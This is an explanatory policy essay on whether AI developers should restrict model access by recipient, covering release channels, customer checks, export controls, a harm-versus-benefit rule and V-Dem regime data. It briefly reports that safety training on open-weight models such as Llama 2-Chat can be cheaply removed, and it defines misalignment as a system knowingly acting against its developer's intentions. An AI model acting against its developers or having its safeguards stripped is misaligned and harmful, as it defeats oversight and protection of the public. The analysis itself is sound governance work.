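# Should decisions to release an AI model depend on who is likely to deploy it?

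## Ways of releasing a model and what each reveals about its users

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that has trained a model must therefore decide who else may use it and how. It can publish the weights for download, keep them on a server and sell access, admit only users it has vetted, or share the model with a few research partners. All of these are releases in the broad sense, since each lets someone outside the company use the model.

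Most existing rules about release concern the model itself. Developers' safety frameworks and laws such as the EU's AI Act attach duties to what a model can do or how much computation went into it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that these rules leave largely open who may have the model. A recipient condition fills that gap by granting or refusing access because of who the recipient is. Examples range from a ban on customers in certain countries to a form that requires a statement of purpose. Whether developers should impose such conditions is partly a moral and political question, but in practice they can apply them only to people they can identify, which depends heavily on how they released the model.

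Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and separated who gets access from where the model runs. A developer can require an application to download a model, or let anyone use a model it hosts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the early precedent for a cautious release, GPT-2. OpenAI published this text generator in four sizes over nine months of 2019, starting with the smallest, because it feared that people would misuse the larger versions for fake news and automated abuse.

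### Four channels

Open weights reveal the least about a model's users, because people run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. In the simplest case, they can download it without applying for access. The developer also cannot recall the model once it is released. Code- and model-sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts that as a real barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy that somebody else kept. Users can also easily remove the developer's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Licence terms can forbid particular uses, but developers struggle to enforce them.

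Cloud companies have account records for some users of open weights, because large models need expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, before the cost of servers. Users who cannot spend that can rent machines from a cloud company. The developer still learns nothing about these users, and smaller models can run on a personal computer, without a cloud account.

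A developer can also make people apply before they download a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends this for models that pass a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, with downloads limited to credentialed researchers. Solaiman considers such application requirements technically unreliable because researchers share files with one another, but grants that they create some obstacle. Weights can leak quickly, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did in 2022, twelve days after Stability AI first released a hosted version.

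With general hosted access, the weights stay on a server, and customers reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer deals with account holders and can ask them questions. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business that wants certain products or models may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and a description of its activities or intended use. Individuals may have to show a passport or similar document. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, so the check protects only particular products. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for some uses, and the company may ban accounts for repeated violations of its rules.

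A host can log requests, limit their number and close a customer's account. Closing the account does not recover the answers the customer already has, which may be enough to train another model, a technique known as distillation.

Much hosted access runs on machines that don't belong to the model's developer, which affects who can see what users do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers many companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude there. For the Claude Fable models, the strongest that Anthropic sells to the general public, Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access, but Amazon does not pass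 the content on to it, so Anthropic monitors use on Bedrock mostly by requiring Amazon to do it. An earlier version of *Data retention* described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that let Amazon share such data with their developers. Amazon can suspend customers who break the terms or ignore its enquiries. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, some eligible business customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026.

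In a trusted access programme, the developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. The developer learns more about these users than about ordinary customers because they have to show that they qualify, and it can limit approval to one organisation or even one project. It can also easily withdraw access. For example, OpenAI, whose Daybreak programme serves cybersecurity work, removed access from some individual accounts after it found a fault in its verification process.

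Research collaboration is the narrowest and most varied release channel. For GPT-2, OpenAI chose four partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. Some arrangements gave the partner the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, and others gave it a secure interface for producing text. A developer can later switch off an interface, but if the partner has a copy, the developer must rely on the contract and the partner's good faith.

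Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, usually get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Fuller access would make their tests more rigorous but could also lead them to leak proprietary information, though the paper considers this unlikely. Much of what is called research access is more restricted. *After the Award* (2026) covers ten programmes for academics, and several of them, such as the University of Toronto's Claude API Credit Award, give out credits for hosted services. The developer has much the same controls over these academics as over any other hosted customer, except that they must first go through a selection process.

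| Channel | What the developer can know about the deployer | Whom it can refuse | What it can monitor | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Almost nothing; a name, if it gates the download | Nobody, once copies circulate | Nothing on other people's machines | No |
| General hosted access | Account details; identity, ownership and purpose if it asks | Any direct customer | Requests and answers on its own servers; on a cloud host, what the contract provides | Yes, for future use |
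| Trusted access programme | Verified identity, line of work, sometimes the project | Any applicant who fails vetting | The same as for hosted access | Yes; the user falls back to the public version |
| Research collaboration | The institution, the researchers and their plan | Anyone, since it picks its partners | Use through an interface; little once a partner has a copy | Yes for an interface; for a copy, only by contract |

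### Who the deployer is

The table's second column assumes that the developer knows which party is the deployer, but often several parties in a chain could count as one. Axon, an American company that supplies police forces, sells a tool that drafts incident reports from recorded audio. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool relies on the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT, and Microsoft says Axon built it on the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The chain runs from OpenAI, the developer, to Microsoft, the cloud platform, then to Axon, the software firm, and finally to a police department.

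A downstream deployer is a person, company or government body that puts a released model to use, directly or inside its own product. Axon is one, and so is the police department, because it decides that its officers will write reports this way. The officer who corrects the draft is an end user, someone who works with the system but did not choose to introduce it. Microsoft is a cloud host, which runs the model on its machines for other people's purposes. A reseller only sells access. Amazon has both roles for Anthropic. It runs Claude itself on Bedrock. For a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, it handles sign-up and subscription, while Anthropic processes the customer's content outside Amazon's systems.

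A customer check usually covers one link of such a chain. OpenAI or Microsoft can examine Axon, but Axon's customers are the police, who have the power to arrest people, and OpenAI and Microsoft may never have dealt with them. Deployers also alter what a model does. Noah Spitzer-Williams of Axon told Fortune that the company had "access to more knobs and dials" than a ChatGPT user. Axon's chief executive described some responses in early tests as insensitive, and the company then limited the product to audio. Axon decided for itself what was fit for police work, and a less careful firm with the same access could have decided differently.

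### Four grounds for sorting recipients

A developer that knows who is applying still has to decide which facts about the applicant should count. The rules now in use or under discussion are based on four grounds.

Regime type is how a state is governed, on a scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. A developer that screens by regime type refuses applicants who belong to, work for or must obey certain kinds of government. Nationality or ownership is a cruder criterion but easier to check, using a passport, head office or share register. The two criteria are often mixed. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies this ownership test by regime type, on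 the grounds that authoritarian states can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

A recipient's track record is what it has done before with comparable technology or powers. Anthropic uses a limited form of track record when it bans users for repeated violations, based only on their conduct on its own service.

Declared purpose is what the applicant says the model is for. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time customers for Claude on Amazon's ordinary commercial service fill in a form with their intended use and a website, and get access immediately. Students can give a GitHub profile as their website. One of the technical routes to the same models does not require the form. The developer can later hold customers to what they declared, but the requirement probably stops very few people from getting access.

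The four grounds can easily conflict. Imagine that a video-software firm in Rotterdam applies for hosted access and says it wants the model to summarise maintenance records for hospitals. A company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of the firm. Three years ago the firm sold a police force a tool for searching camera footage. The police used it to identify peaceful demonstrators, and the firm kept supplying the force after newspapers reported this.

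The firm qualifies for access if it is judged by its declared purpose. It probably does not qualify if judged by its track record, or does so only with conditions that keep it away from police work. Anthropic's rule on ownership excludes it. Regime type gives no clear answer until someone specifies whose regime counts, because the Netherlands is a liberal democracy but the majority owner answers to a government that is not. If a Norwegian pension fund bought the Shanghai company's shares, the objections based on ownership and regime type would disappear, but the firm's record of conduct towards the demonstrators would not change. A developer has to decide which of these facts it cares about before it can design a check, because each requires different evidence.

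### Customer checks and export controls

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, both before the sale and while the service runs. Banks use these checks to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes proposals to extend them to cloud companies that rent out enough computing power to train advanced models. The provider would verify each large customer, check its name against international watchlists, log its use of the service and refuse anyone it could not verify. The US Department of Commerce has proposed rules that would require cloud providers to vet their foreign users. In a related practice, OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for verification. KYC only supplies facts about customers, so a separate rule has to determine which facts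 lead to a refusal.

An export control is one such rule, with the force of law. It requires a government licence before listed items, or items meant for listed users or uses, go to foreigners. Much of what it covers is dual-use technology, which has ordinary civilian uses as well as military, repressive or criminal ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an intruder get in. An export control can apply even when nothing crosses a border. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to that model and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every person using the models, including people who reached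 them through someone else's product. It cut off all its customers, including Americans. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London security think tank RUSI, attributes this to the difficulty of complying more narrowly. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

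## The argument for choosing by recipient, premise by premise

The order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, whatever they wanted the model for. Refusing people as a class needs more justification than keeping a dangerous product from everybody, because the seller treats two customers differently although both would get the same thing. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. The same model does more harm in some hands than in others.
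2. A developer can tell in advance which hands those are.
3. Refusal lowers what the refused can do, or at least delays it.
4. The harm avoided is greater than the benefit that harmless people lose.
5. Whoever refuses has the standing to do so.

A recipient condition needs all five premises to hold. For example, a developer might be right that a police force will misuse its model, but refusing to supply it will achieve nothing if the force can quickly download an equivalent.

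### Harm that depends on the user

Few people dispute premise 1 in its plain form, since many of a model's abilities are dual-use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that either an intruder or a security professional could ask for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. Toh and Jain describe some capabilities as "dangerous in some hands and harmless in most". Skill matters as well as intent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that developers often don't specify whether the attacker they have in mind is a novice or an expert, though the difference can change the outcome significantly.

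But much of the harm from AI has nothing to do with bad users. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and from mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing it. A model that gives bad medical advice gives it to everyone. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), predicts that such accidents will increase with the number of users. Choosing recipients carefully does little to prevent them except by limiting how many people use the model.

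Some misuse is also too common for choosing recipients to help. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines sexual images altered to show real people without their consent. The offenders are typically individuals or online groups, often making pictures of people they know, and no test of regime, nationality or ownership would identify them. So premise 1 supports choosing by recipient mainly for deliberate misuse that takes unusual skill, money or authority. To settle whether the premise holds for a particular capability, researchers would have to give the same model to different kinds of user, compare what they manage with and without it, and check the results against records of who caused real incidents.

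### Telling misusers apart in advance

Anderljung and Hazell suggest checking customers against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations on the US Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. These lists can only include those whom someone already suspects.

A user's intent is hard to see at sign-up and often remains so later. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching software for flaws is not necessarily misuse, so even a host that reads every request will find it hard to tell which requests are misuse. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour some restrictions on access, concede that these are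 often blunt because they come so long before the harm. Someone who intervenes later can see what the user produced and did with it.

This is a good reason to give people access and monitor how they use it, which is roughly how criminal law treats most tools. The exceptions are cases where waiting for misuse is too dangerous. Governments restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons, for example, because the damage from an attack is so hard to limit.

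A proper test of premise 2 would score applicants for risk, admit them all, and count how many of the high scorers misused the model. No sensible developer would run this test with a dangerous model, but a developer that refuses everyone it suspects never learns how often its suspicions were wrong. The best available evidence is probably what applicants did with older, weaker technology. Whether their government's regime type helps predict misuse beyond that record is an empirical question.

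### Substitution and delay

A refused applicant may use a comparable model from another source, which is known as substitution. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, lists three ways round a refusal: open models just behind the most capable ones, theft, and independent development, which it describes as possible for Chinese intelligence services. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that is right, refusing a competent attacker mostly delays him until open-weight models catch up.

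The wait can still be valuable if defenders get the stronger model first and use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally strong one. If they repair nothing, the attack still happens, only later. Refusal may also stop less determined attackers altogether. Anderljung and Hazell, discussing models that can design toxins, argue that reducing the number of people able to cause harm is worthwhile even if some could train their own model.

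Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for amateurs than for states. This weakens the case for conditions based on regime type, which are aimed largely at states. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive, says that his main concern is authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. Refusing to sell these governments access does little to stop that, except where it prevents distillation. Settling the matter would require evidence of how many refused customers switch, how long they take, and how much worse the replacement is.

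### A rule for weighing harm against loss

Premise 4 is a comparison, and a short formula makes it explicit. Refuse a group when

**p·e·(1 − s)·H > (1 − p)·B**

p is the share of the group who would misuse the model, e is the share of refusals that keep someone out, and s is the share of those kept out who find a substitute. H is the average harm per misuser, and B is the loss to each harmless member. The left side is the harm avoided per member of the group and the right side is the benefit lost per member, so the size of the group doesn't affect the comparison.

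Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people would misuse the model, and that e and s are both 0.5. Of the 100 misusers, 50 get in anyway, perhaps under a false name, and 25 of the other 50 find a substitute. Refusing all 10,000 people therefore stops 25 misusers and denies 9,900 harmless people access. That is 396 harmless people for every misuser stopped, so refusal does more good than harm only if H exceeds 396 times B. If access is worth $500 to each harmless person, the average misuser would have to do more than $198,000 of damage. A petty fraudster might do less than that, but an intruder who shuts down a hospital's computers could easily do more.

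Suppose instead that the developer vets individuals, using a check that catches 80% of misusers and wrongly refuses 10% of everybody else. The check identifies 80 of the 100 misusers and, with the same evasion and substitution as before, stops 20 of them, while 990 harmless people lose access. The threshold falls to 49.5 times B. Vetting stops slightly fewer misusers than the blanket refusal, but it lets 8,910 harmless people keep access.

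The numbers are illustrative, and none comes from data on real applicants. Their use is in showing which quantities matter most. With e held at 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Policy | Share who would misuse (p) | Share who find a substitute (s) | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the whole group | 1% | 50% | 396 × B |
| Refuse the whole group | 10% | 50% | 36 × B |
| Refuse the whole group | 1% | 90% | 1,980 × B |
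| Vet individuals (80% caught, 10% wrongly refused) | 1% | 50% | about 50 × B |
| Vet individuals (80% caught, 10% wrongly refused) | 1% | 90% | about 248 × B |

Raising p from 1% to 10% strengthens the case for refusal slightly more than good vetting does. So it is easier to justify refusing a police unit with a bad record than refusing a whole nationality, most of whose members want help with ordinary work. If 90% find a substitute, each threshold is five times as high.

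It may be optimistic to assume that a check would catch 80% of bad customers and wrongly refuse only 10% of good ones. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Spotting bad customers is a different task, but a check with those rates would leave the threshold at about 137.

The rule closely resembles one that Anderljung and Hazell published. They multiply a Value Ratio, which compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of legitimate use, by a Targetedness Ratio, which measures how much more a restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. With the vetting figures above, the product exceeds 1 exactly when H exceeds 49.5 times B.

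The most serious objection to premise 4 is that B may be very large for some of the people refused, including those the refusal is supposed to protect. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes how activists have used AI assistants to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents. He adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which already excludes billions of people, many of them under authoritarian rule. *Asymmetry by Design* makes a similar point about security staff. If developers keep a capability from defenders while attackers obtain it elsewhere, organisations become steadily more exposed. Refusing a hospital's security team therefore also harms its patients, and B has to include that harm.

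Harmless people find substitutes too, so B should count only what they lose even after switching. Evidence on B would come from asking people who lost access what they did instead and how much worse off they were. The best source for H is the recorded harm from past incidents, although a few catastrophes could account for most of the average and the records may contain none.

### What the rule leaves out

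Under the formula, refusing a misuser who then finds a substitute achieves nothing, even if he lost half a year. Counting the delay would lower the threshold, as would counting deterrence, if some customers behave because they fear losing access. Counting retaliation would raise it, because a refused government may close its own market to the developer's country or spend more on a domestic rival.

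The formula also treats s as fixed, although one developer's refusal can influence the next. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called such effects spirals in a 1975 paper, according to course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). An act that seems to make no difference can matter a good deal once other people respond to it. If one company's refusal makes it easier for others to refuse, fewer people find a substitute.

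The rule also omits complicity. When everyone can find a substitute, s is 1 and the left side is zero, so the rule recommends supplying anyone. But according to the complicity argument, supplying a wrongdoer is wrong even if someone else would have supplied him.

The standard reply is that a sale harms nobody if it doesn't change what happens. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and gives an example from 2014, when Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy demonstrators. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, called the gas's origin a rather immaterial point, since the police could have bought it from the United States.

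Philosophers who judge acts by their results find this hard to resist. Others think an act can be wrong without making the outcome worse, but even they sometimes care whether it makes a difference. Christensen discusses Bernard Williams's case in which a soldier about to kill twenty villagers offers to spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, shoots one. Many such philosophers would let Jim shoot, partly because that villager will die anyway. In Victor Tadros's version, there is only one villager, whom the soldier will kill regardless, and Jim gets some jellybeans if he does it himself. Shooting now saves nobody and seems plainly wrong. Christensen notes that an arms dealer differs from Jim because he usually foresees the harm without needing it for his profit, but still finds it plausible to object that the dealer exploits other people's vulnerability for gain.

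Christensen intends his own reply to persuade even people who judge actions only by their results. He argues that a sale can insult the victims, who reasonably take it to mean that the seller does not care what happens to them, and that another supplier's willingness to sell does not cancel that injury. He also doubts that sellers often know their sale makes no difference, since they would need to know what rivals offer, in what quantity, when and at what price. The same uncertainty applies to s, because a refused agency may find another model but pay more for it and get worse results.

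A more ambitious version of the standard reply is that the supplier does some good by staying involved. British ministers argued that arming Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen gave Britain influence over how the Saudis fought. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, accepts that such an argument could work in principle but concludes that Britain had not plausibly used its influence to do enough good to offset the harm. An AI developer that hosts its model may have a better argument, because it keeps some control over the customer. But that control helps only if the developer checks what the customer is doing and is willing to lose the account.

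Legal philosophers also disagree about what complicity requires. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that people take part in another's wrong only if they contribute causally to it. On this view, it matters whether a supplier causes a harm that a rival's product would otherwise have caused.

Even if the complicity argument succeeds, it gives a developer a reason to refuse a known wrongdoer, and perhaps a probable one, but almost no reason to refuse a group in which 99 people out of 100 would do no wrong, because supplying those 99 does not make the developer complicit in anything.

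### Standing to refuse

Even if a refusal would do more good than harm, the one making it is usually a private company deciding about people in other countries who have no say in its rules. The company also has its own interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations, which Amodei rejected, that Anthropic was trying to shield its closed models from competition.

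One defence is that sellers choose their customers all the time, and that selling to everybody is also a choice, and one that can harm people. This is persuasive when a rejected customer can buy from another seller, but less so in a concentrated market. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that American enterprises use through APIs in their working systems.

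Premises 3 and 5 are in tension here. A refusal is effective only if the applicant has no comparable alternative, but that is also when it looks most like an exercise of public power, for which people expect reasons and a chance to appeal. Toh and Jain would have regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, administer access. Evidence can show whether a developer applies its conditions to profitable customers as well as unprofitable ones, and whether it corrects its mistakes, but it cannot settle who has standing.

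### Judging the model alone

One rival view ignores the recipient and bases the decision on tests of what the model can do. If the model lacks dangerous capabilities, anybody may have it. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards for everyone or withholds the model. Developers' safety frameworks already lean towards this view, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks. The view is attractive because other people can repeat a test of a model, whereas a judgement about an applicant's intentions is partly a guess. It also avoids denying honest engineers access because of their nationality.

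How much a capability matters depends on what people could already do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues define a model's marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse it brings, beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. In their six-step method, the analyst names the threat and the likely culprits, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied this method to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

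A preliminary analysis from February 2024 found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws and a considerable amount in fake sexual images. The finding on software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and it should not be applied to current models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical when users can get round a model's safeguards, and gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

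Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The second comparison can hide a large rise in risk. If each of ten successive releases raises risk by 10% over the previous one, each increase looks modest, but the total risk ends up about 2.6 times as high. GovAI names six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that consider risk relative to competitors' models. It fears that standards could erode slowly in this way, or collapse suddenly after one company relaxes its own. Selling to a dubious customer because they "would get it anyway" carries the same risk, since each such sale makes that claim more likely to be true for the next seller.

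Dual-use capabilities are the hardest case for a rule that ignores recipients. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a developer following such a rule must either give it to attackers or keep it from defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* instead proposes promoting access to weak capabilities, managing access to stronger ones, and denying the strongest by default to all but a few defenders. According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind likewise starts by testing the model, and considers restricting access to vetted users and purposes only if the tests find dangerous capabilities.

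This combination seems sensible and agrees with the decision rule. When a model can do little damage, H is small and hardly any refusal is justified, so the developer doesn't need to ask who the recipient is. In practice, however, Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly, so test results may soon be out of date. He would regulate the company as a whole.

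### Releasing openly

The other rival view holds that the greater danger is a few companies or governments controlling a technology on which everyone else depends, and that developers should publish weights so that nobody holds a monopoly. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to matching American models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many others signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter compares these models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

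Kapoor and colleagues give the fullest version of the case. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say and do, while people with the weights can change it for their own purposes. Open weights also let outsiders study a model, adapt it to neglected languages and use it on confidential data. And when many products depend on one closed model, a single flaw can affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge limits to these benefits. Training remains expensive: the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million at early-2024 prices. Open weights are also unlikely to make the market for chips less concentrated.

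Gladstein's argument is more about privacy than access. Even if a closed developer gives a dissident access, it can read her requests, and her government can demand the records. Running a model on her own computer avoids this, although he concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the work activists need. Better vetting would not meet his objection, because vetting requires her to identify herself.

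The decision rule includes the harm that recipients might do but leaves out the harm that a developer or its government might do with a model that few others have. Someone who fears concentrated power more than scattered misuse could therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion. The reply is that open weights also reach the worst recipients, who can remove the safeguards.

Amodei's position sits between the two rivals. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Yet Anthropic refuses hosted access to companies based on who owns them, so it judges open weights by capability but its own customers partly by identity. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change with later models. A developer unsure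 whether its next model's benefits outweigh those risks can refuse people access now and admit them later, but it cannot take back published weights.

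## Regime type as a ground for refusal

A developer that refuses customers by regime type assumes that how a state is governed predicts what customers there will do with a model. It also needs a way to decide which states to refuse, and the obvious choice is a ranking made by political scientists. One of the best known comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.

### Where an index draws the line

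V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to judge matters such as how heavily a government censors the media and whether the executive respects the constitution. Its researchers combine these judgements into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. One part of the index covers elections and the freedoms of speech and association that make them meaningful, and the other covers civil liberties and how far courts and the legislature restrain the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) also uses the data to sort countries into four regime types.

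| Type | What defines it | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that restrain the government | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Israel |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 46% | India, Hungary, Singapore, Ukraine, Russia |
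| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

A developer would struggle to find an acceptable boundary in this table. A rule that admits only liberal democracies excludes the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A rule that admits every country classed as a democracy still excludes Ukraine, although *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, names it among the democracies that most urgently need AI to defend themselves. If the developer lowers the threshold to admit Ukraine, India and Singapore, it also admits Russia. It could instead use the underlying index and pick a score that separates Ukraine from Russia, but it would then be choosing the score to fit the countries it wants to admit.

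Measurement error also makes it uncertain how to classify states near a boundary. Nord and colleagues count 13 democracies that might be autocracies, including Kenya and Nigeria, and 8 autocracies that might be democracies, including Mexico and Indonesia, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for past years annually, so a country close to the line can cross it because of a correction. Any threshold has borderline cases, and a developer could respond by asking applicants from those countries more questions. It would be hard to defend serving a company in Nairobi while refusing an identical one in Mexico City.

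### Why autocracies might be worse customers

Officials in a democracy who turn a surveillance tool on their critics may lose a court case, face a newspaper investigation or lose the next election. These checks often fail, but an autocrat faces fewer of them. An autocracy can also order a company to hand over technology or data, and the company has little chance of resisting. Anthropic gives this as the reason for its rule on ownership. Democracies give companies orders too, as the United States did in June 2026, but a company there can fight its government in court, as Anthropic has in its dispute with the Pentagon.

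Amodei's essay is the most developed statement of the argument by the head of an AI company. He argues that dictators need soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. AI could remove those limits. He worries most about swarms of armed drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice on gaining power. He also argues that each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever leads may be hard to catch. He would therefore refuse to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and would supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of the United States and its democratic allies.

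Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies first gain a clear lead in AI, then share the benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. A government could meet this condition through its foreign policy while remaining an autocracy at home.

Amodei ranks dangers by regime type and also by how much AI an actor has, how much political power it starts with, and whether it has a history of repression. He puts China first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of non-democratic countries that merely host large data centres. He ranks democracies this high because AI needs so few operators that officials could get round the safeguards that normally protect citizens. If he is right, elections alone do not make a government a safe customer. Its courts, legislature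 and press must also be able to discover what a few officials are doing and stop them, so a developer should give more weight to the parts of a democracy index that measure these checks than to the overall score.

### The trade in surveillance AI

Amodei's case rests mostly on reasoning about future systems, while the best data on whether regime type predicts misuse come from an older technology, facial recognition. For the 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected announcements and news reports of international deals. They started with the bibliography of a Carnegie Endowment report on surveillance, then searched for deals by every company it named and by 2,878 others in a financial database. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year, and research assistants checked the results. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021,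 with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

The four economists used the Polity index to divide importers into two groups, mature democracies and a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the two traded in surveillance AI at all. They compared the results with trade in other advanced products, such as robots, to account for some countries trading more of everything.

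China, the largest exporter, was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for any such difference in its sales of other advanced technology. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 42 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The estimate for the United States was minus 1.5 points, with a range of about minus 17 to plus 14, so the data showed no detectable bias. Beraja and colleagues' 2023 version also detected none in American exports. However, a direct comparison estimated that China's bias towards less democratic buyers was 32 points greater than America's.

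American companies' own restrictions probably do not explain the difference. Three of the 23 American firms in the data had announced bans. IBM's depended on the buyer's regime type, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments. In deals made before the first ban, Microsoft's in 2018, American exports leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, more than they did after the bans. American firms may also have kept quiet about sales to unsavoury governments, but Beraja and colleagues got very similar results when they excluded the United States from their comparisons of China with the rest of the world.

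Regime type predicts whether a state buys surveillance AI from China much better than it predicts whether the state buys it at all. Across all exporters, autocracies and weak democracies were nearly 4 points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced technology, but the gap was about 3 points smaller for surveillance AI. Allowing for economic size and distance, an autocracy was therefore about as likely as a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from a given country. Mature democracies, which tend to be richer, made more purchases, with an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5.

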